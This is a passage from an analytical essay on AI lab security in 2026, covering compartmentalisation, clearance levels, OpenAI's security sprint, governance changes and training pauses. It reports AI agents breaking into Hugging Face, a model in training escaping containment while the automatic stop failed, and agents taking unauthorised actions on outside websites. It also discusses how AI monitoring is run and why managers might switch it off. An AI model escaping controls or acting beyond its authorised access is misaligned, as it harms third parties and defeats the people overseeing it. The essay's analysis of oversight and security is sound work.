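| 3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer alerts security staff | Her own team's work and a less revealing summary |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that identifies it | The same, but the lab can trace a leaked copy |
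| 5 | An administrator passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a drive | Her own team's work and the summary, with no digital route to the other team |

Moving from the first level to the second seems to bring the most benefit for the effort. It takes a conversation between two managers, and it prevents a thief with Dr Chen's account from getting the recipe. It also lets staff answer a colleague's question without giving her access to the whole project, which OpenAI's early tents seem not to have allowed.

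A summary also has drawbacks. It answers only the question Dr Chen asked, and if she had read the full recipe, she might have noticed a problem that neither team had thought of. Someone on the other team also has to stop work to write the summary, which is easy once a month but would be a full-time job at fifty requests a week.

The two highest levels also affect employees' personal lives. At the fourth, the lab restricts foreign travel, reviews what staff post on social media and makes them take holidays so that colleagues can spot irregularities while they are away. At the fifth, it bans remote work on protected insights and provides living quarters on site. Some researchers would leave for other jobs because of these rules, taking what they know with them.

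### Applying strict rules to fewer people

Labs could make strict rules more tolerable by applying them to fewer staff. If the rules take up a tenth of each person's time, a lab with 4,000 employees would lose the work of 400 full-time staff by applying them to everyone, but only 10 by applying them to 100 people.

Thiergart and colleagues would assign each job one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. Staff at the lowest level would pass basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the third level they would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs, and at the fifth they would accept restrictions that continue after they leave. One contributor to the scheme, writing online as luiscosio, said it would also grade assets. The label on a set of weights or a tool would determine who could use it,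 where it could run and whether the work needed two people.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies apply a stricter default standard to internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. The burden would fall mainly on the newest models, but those are the ones researchers most want to use.

The number of people under strict rules could still grow quickly. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every access point to the protected network sits inside a hardened zone. Only people at the fifth level, the highest clearance, may enter a zone without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. The draft also bans wireless devices and video calls in the zones. If a lab does most of its frontier research on that network, most of its researchers will need either the highest clearance or an escort. Most staff can avoid these rules only if much of the valuable research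 happens outside the network.

Ideas are harder to classify by sensitivity than jobs or files. A researcher may not know that an idea is important until it works, and by then she may have discussed it with many colleagues.

### Google's redesign after Aurora

Google offers the best-known evidence that a company can tighten access without slowing its staff. In December 2009 it discovered that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property, in attacks later called Operation Aurora. Companies at the time commonly trusted any device inside their network, so an intruder who took over one machine could often reach many others.

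Google replaced this approach with BeyondCorp, which its engineers described in articles from 2014 onwards. BeyondCorp gives nobody extra trust for being in the office. When an employee opens an internal application, a gateway checks her identity and the condition of her device to decide whether to let her in.

In return, staff could work from a café or an airport without first connecting through a virtual private network, the encrypted tunnel that most companies required. Google also introduced the system gradually. Its engineers tested the new rules against employees' real network traffic, looked for work that the rules would interrupt, and fixed those problems before enforcing them. This preparation may matter more than the technology, because employees who can still do their jobs have less reason to try to get around the rules.

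BeyondCorp is a good counterexample to the idea that security always slows work down, although the evidence comes from the people who built it, and they had no similar company without it for comparison. A lab that still relies on clumsy older checks might become both faster and more secure by replacing them. Anthropic already uses some similar methods, including hardware keys and access decisions that depend on a user's circumstances.

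BeyondCorp is much less relevant to the theft of weights by staff. It checks that the right person is using a suitable device, but doesn't limit what that person can take. Linwei Ding was an authorised employee with a company laptop when he copied Google's documents, years after Google had introduced the system. To protect weights from someone like him, a lab has to restrict people who pass every identity check. Google could give employees more freedom about where they worked because it could identify them better. Egress limits and sealed enclaves take freedom away, and Google's experience doesn't suggest that researchers would barely notice them.

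### The missing measurements

No lab appears to have published a before-and-after measure of research output for any of these controls. OpenAI's tenting is known from a few people's complaints, and Anthropic gave no data for its claim about engineering speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on 20 experts, who generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the strongest measures were worth the burden. The experts had no measurements of that burden to argue from.

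Comparing a team's output before and after a control is added could easily mislead. OpenAI successfully developed o1 inside a tent, but nobody knows whether the company would have finished it sooner without one. AI tools have also changed research while labs were adding controls. If the tools double a team's output and a new control then reduces it by 5%, the team still produces 90% more than before, and the comparison doesn't show the loss.

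A lab would learn more by introducing a control in some teams a few months before others and comparing the two groups over the same period. Waiting times are even easier to measure. Anthropic's two-party system handles both access requests and approvals, so the company could probably calculate the average delay from its logs, but it has not published that figure.

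## Giving security more people, time and authority

Compartments and egress limits restrict what researchers can see and move. A lab can also change how its staff spend their time and give someone the power to stop a project. OpenAI did both in 2026, and outsiders can see part of what it gave up from its public announcements.

### OpenAI's security sprint

In 2026 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people from its security, research and product teams to a security sprint. They worked on more than 100 service areas, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. Earlier that year, when two employees asked for better monitoring of tests, executives had answered that the tests had to stay on schedule. By contrast, the company called the sprint an all-hands effort that took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

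AI agents did much of the routine work. They listed the company's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried to reproduce them on running services and wrote the fixes, while people reviewed the important changes. The agents needed a lot of correction. Their early severity ratings were too broad, and 37% of the findings were duplicates, so at one point staff stopped passing findings to other teams until the sorting improved.

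OpenAI's teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of the sprint. They had collected existing findings into a shared backlog and started on urgent problems before they finished listing the company's systems. At least some of the 53 were therefore probably known already, but nobody had had time to fix them. If so, the sprint did well to clear them quickly, but OpenAI had left known, serious issues open in the months before it.

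The figure is hard to judge because OpenAI didn't say how many issues there were in total or how many its teams normally closed. Closing 53 would be an excellent result if there were 60 issues but a small start if there were 5,000. If the teams normally closed 40 such issues a day, the sprint made little difference.

OpenAI also reported that engineers rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes, which implies at least 187 fixes, because one rollback among fewer would round to a higher percentage. Engineers usually roll back a fix when it breaks something, so the low rate mainly shows that the fixes rarely disrupted OpenAI's services. A fix that disrupted nothing but left the weakness open would count as a success. OpenAI also found in follow-up checks that some approved fixes had not yet reached all the machines that needed them.

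To settle whether the sprint made OpenAI harder to break into, the same outside red team would have to attack before and after it, with the same access and the same amount of time. OpenAI has brought in Cathedral for its next sprint, but Cathedral can't measure what the first sprint achieved because it arrived afterward.

The amount of work involved is equally uncertain, since OpenAI did not say how long the sprint lasted. If 250 people worked on it full time for a week, it took about five person-years. If they worked on it for three months, it took more than 60.

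In a separate report, one person told Reuters that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its "production engineers" in August to improve its security infrastructure, according to the version AsiaOne published. Other accounts of the move have "product engineers" and describe it as temporary. Production engineers usually keep existing services running, which is already close to security work. Product engineers build new features, so moving a quarter of them would have delayed things that customers pay for. Neither group consists of researchers, so the move may have slowed product work more than research. It is unclear whether these engineers were among the 250.

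### Who is in charge, and who can stop a run

Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development, reassigned the engineers. Two people told Reuters that he had recently taken charge of the effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. He can move engineers to security work without first persuading the person they work for, which security leaders usually can't do. But he is also responsible for the products those engineers would otherwise be building. When a launch is late, he will have to choose between his product and security goals, whereas a separate head of security could argue with him.

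Other changes at OpenAI have brought risk work closer to the people who build models. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, relaying a report by The Information, reports that Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security. Safety went to the chief research officer and security to Greg Brockman, the president. The site is obscure, but employees also told *The New York Times* that Brockman made many of the everyday security decisions. In July 2026 the head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role, according to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

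OpenAI and the press disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, covered the claim that it had. Constantin (2026), in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*, added that OpenAI says the team remains. CTech reported that Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

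There is a good case for having risk specialists work alongside researchers. Before the Hugging Face incident, one group of staff knew things about the agents' behaviour that did not reach the leaders who needed to know, and people who work side by side are more likely to share such information. But a specialist whose manager is waiting for a model has a reason to call a risk acceptable. OpenAI could avoid this conflict by seating its risk specialists with the researchers but having someone other than the research manager decide their promotions.

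The board's Safety and Security Committee is now further from these pressures than any executive. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was to lead it, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). The committee has since become independent, with authority to delay a release. OpenAI did not mention the committee when announcing the training pause of August 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it had any part in that decision.

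The power to interrupt a run has changed more clearly. OpenAI said in August that the most severe alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams together, which should make it harder for a warning to stay with whoever is on call. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* described the new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity as a requirement, but OpenAI said only that it was "expected". An engineer about to stop an expensive run might want the backing of a requirement. Still, half an hour would be a large improvement on July, when responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests.

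Responders also need tools that work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September a model in training again got past OpenAI's controls and the automatic stop failed. Senior reviewers can now veto safety cases, but this run's safety case had assumed that the controls would hold. A veto won't prevent a dangerous run if the reviewer relies on a safety case that is wrong.

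Anthropic's ASL-3 deadline in 2025 gave its security team some leverage over other teams. A recommendation, like those in Google DeepMind's framework, strengthens a security chief's case but doesn't decide the outcome. But both companies' policies mostly concern what a model can do and what protections it needs, so they are a poor guide to whether either security chief could stop a run if a research leader objected.

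### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

Outsiders rarely see how much security slows a lab's work, because nobody announces that a researcher spent a morning waiting for permission, but they did see the pauses of 2026.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Right after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case |
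| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Between the July incident and 18 August | After two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra, a model with exceptional hacking skills | 7 August | Case by case, with much still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | On hold by 18 August | No public date |
| Training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | About 25 September | Training and internal use from 1 October |

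OpenAI put work on Astra on hold the day it decided that the model might have critical hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the hold would last until the work met stricter security controls. OpenAI also stopped some other work because of what a different model had done.

In September OpenAI first stopped only the run in which the new incident had occurred. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again itself. The wider pause lasted about six days. Training restarted on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

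It is unclear what happened to the largest run. In August, eWeek noted that OpenAI had given no restart date. The October announcement covered frontier reinforcement learning in general, which may or may not have included that run. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR study misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning run. That run was apparently under way or planned by then, but it could be a different one from the run that was stopped.

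The pauses were less disruptive than their length suggests, because much of the company kept working. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products. Researchers whose runs had stopped could presumably analyse old results or plan new experiments, and other teams could use some of the idle chips. But the table leaves out the time staff spent rebuilding research systems, moving work onto them and going through records of what the models had done. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

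Monitoring may reduce output more than any of the pauses, because it has to run every day, while a pause ends. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If the number of chips is fixed, monitoring takes up 20 of every 120 units of computing power, or about one sixth, which over a year equals about two months of the affected work. The loss doesn't apply to everything OpenAI does, and the percentage varies a great deal between tasks.

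OpenAI had several reasons to accept these drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that it was raising its standards because its models were becoming more capable. Both the break-in and the models' growing capability probably played a part. A pause may also reassure lawmakers, and it is a sign to investors that the next model is unusually powerful.

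Pausing training in September was a real concession for OpenAI, which was racing other labs. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. President Trump had said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could not count on the government to stop its rivals too. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again.

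### Recruits, bounties and performance reviews

Hiring security specialists takes almost no time from researchers. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Constantin cites the *Financial Times* for these details. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, who served twice as deputy director of the CIA.

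These people know how a foreign intelligence service approaches an employee, which few software engineers do. But they come from agencies whose staff accept vetting and searches as part of the job, while an AI researcher who dislikes such rules can move to a rival. They also have to distinguish spies from critics, who can be hard to tell apart at first, since an employee who sends documents to outsiders may be working for a foreign government or asking an independent researcher about a safety problem. After OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October, its staff have reason to wonder how carefully the company makes that distinction.

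New hires are a poor measure of a lab's commitment to security unless one also counts departures. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI dismissed members of its insider risk team, which was supposed to keep details such as model weights from leaking. OpenAI may have replaced them with better people or left the positions empty.

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report a weakness. OpenAI raised its top award from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The base maximum stayed at $100,000, and very few people will earn it. The more useful change was to the ranges for medium, high and critical findings, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average. By then OpenAI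 had paid only modest rewards to Hacktron and Patrick Wardle's team.

Higher bounties should bring in more reports, but these could sit unanswered, as Wardle's did at first, unless staff have time to read them and fix the problems. A bounty doesn't reward the engineer who has to drop a feature to make the fix, and her pay and promotion are more likely to affect what she does first.

OpenAI has taken a step in that direction with its senior leaders. Under the training rules it published in September, a training run can't continue without a safety case, and senior leaders answer for that case in their performance reviews. This ties both a leader's prospects and approval for the run to something other than speed. But a safety case mainly covers whether the model will behave safely and whether the lab can contain it, so a leader could do well on it while neglecting to guard against theft by staff.

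A manager whose bonus depends on having no incidents has a reason to call the next incident a false alarm. A lab would do better to reward teams for reporting problems early and fixing them on time, even though its incident count would then go up.

### Whether the changes will last

Mahairas's appointment, the first large rise in bounties and Anthropic's advisory council all came before July 2026. OpenAI had therefore adopted some measures that caused little disruption to its other work before the Hugging Face incident publicly embarrassed it. After the incident, it reassigned engineers and paused training for long periods, which were the most disruptive of its known security measures.

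The hold on Astra is the best evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on a test result and the model that had attacked Hugging Face was a different one. Yet the hold began 17 days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, when carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. Public information may also make the link between incidents and pauses look stronger than it is, because a lab that quietly stopped a run in 2025 would have had little reason to tell anyone.

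A sprint's effects can fade quickly. Suppose a sprint cuts a lab's backlog from 1,000 weaknesses to 200, but after the borrowed engineers return to their teams, the lab adds 20 more weaknesses a week than it repairs. The backlog will be back at 1,000 in 40 weeks. Brockman argues in *The Defender's Window* that every company's "tech debt", the problems left by old shortcuts in its code, hides significant flaws. If a company keeps taking shortcuts, it will create more of these flaws.

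OpenAI says it has turned the sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, in which AI agents keep searching for weaknesses and preparing fixes. If this works, the backlog won't necessarily grow back when the engineers leave. The number of known weaknesses might still rise because the agents will find more of them, so how long serious ones stay open is a better measure than the total. OpenAI announced plans in November for another sprint, which could mean that the company is still committed or that ordinary work isn't keeping up.

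In August, eWeek wrote that the bigger test would be whether OpenAI's next Preparedness Framework made the emergency safeguards permanent. A written rule would help, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to switch off the monitoring. A manager who is short of chips before a launch could get 20% more work out of the same machines without it. Few outsiders would notice, though METR might if it goes on to examine OpenAI's monitoring.
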